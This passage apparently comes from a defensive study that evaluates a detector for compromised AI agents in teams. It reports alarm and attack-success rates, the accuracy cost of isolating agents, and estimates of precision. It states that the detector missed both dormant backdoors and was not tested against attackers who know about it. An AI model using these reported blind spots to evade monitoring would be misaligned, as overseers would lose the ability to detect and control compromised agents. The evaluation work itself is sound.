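| Alarm before harm | 15 of 20 compromised agents |
| Attack success | 16 of 20 without the defence, 3 of 20 with it |
| Right answers without an attacker | 180 of 200 teams with the defence off, 160 of 200 with it on |
| Not tested | Attackers who know the detector, agents on other language models |

The intervals assume that the agents are independent.

Readers can adapt these figures to their own agents. At 2% prevalence, an operator whose agents do only ordinary work can expect precision of about 38%. If all the agents' work resembles an attack, precision falls to about 6%. The breakdown by attack shows that the detector found neither of the dormant backdoors, so checking the models separately would be sensible.

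Most operators would probably use this detector to pause agents or fill a review queue rather than to isolate agents automatically. Isolation prevents most of the attacks, but it makes the teams lose one in nine of their right answers on days without an attacker.
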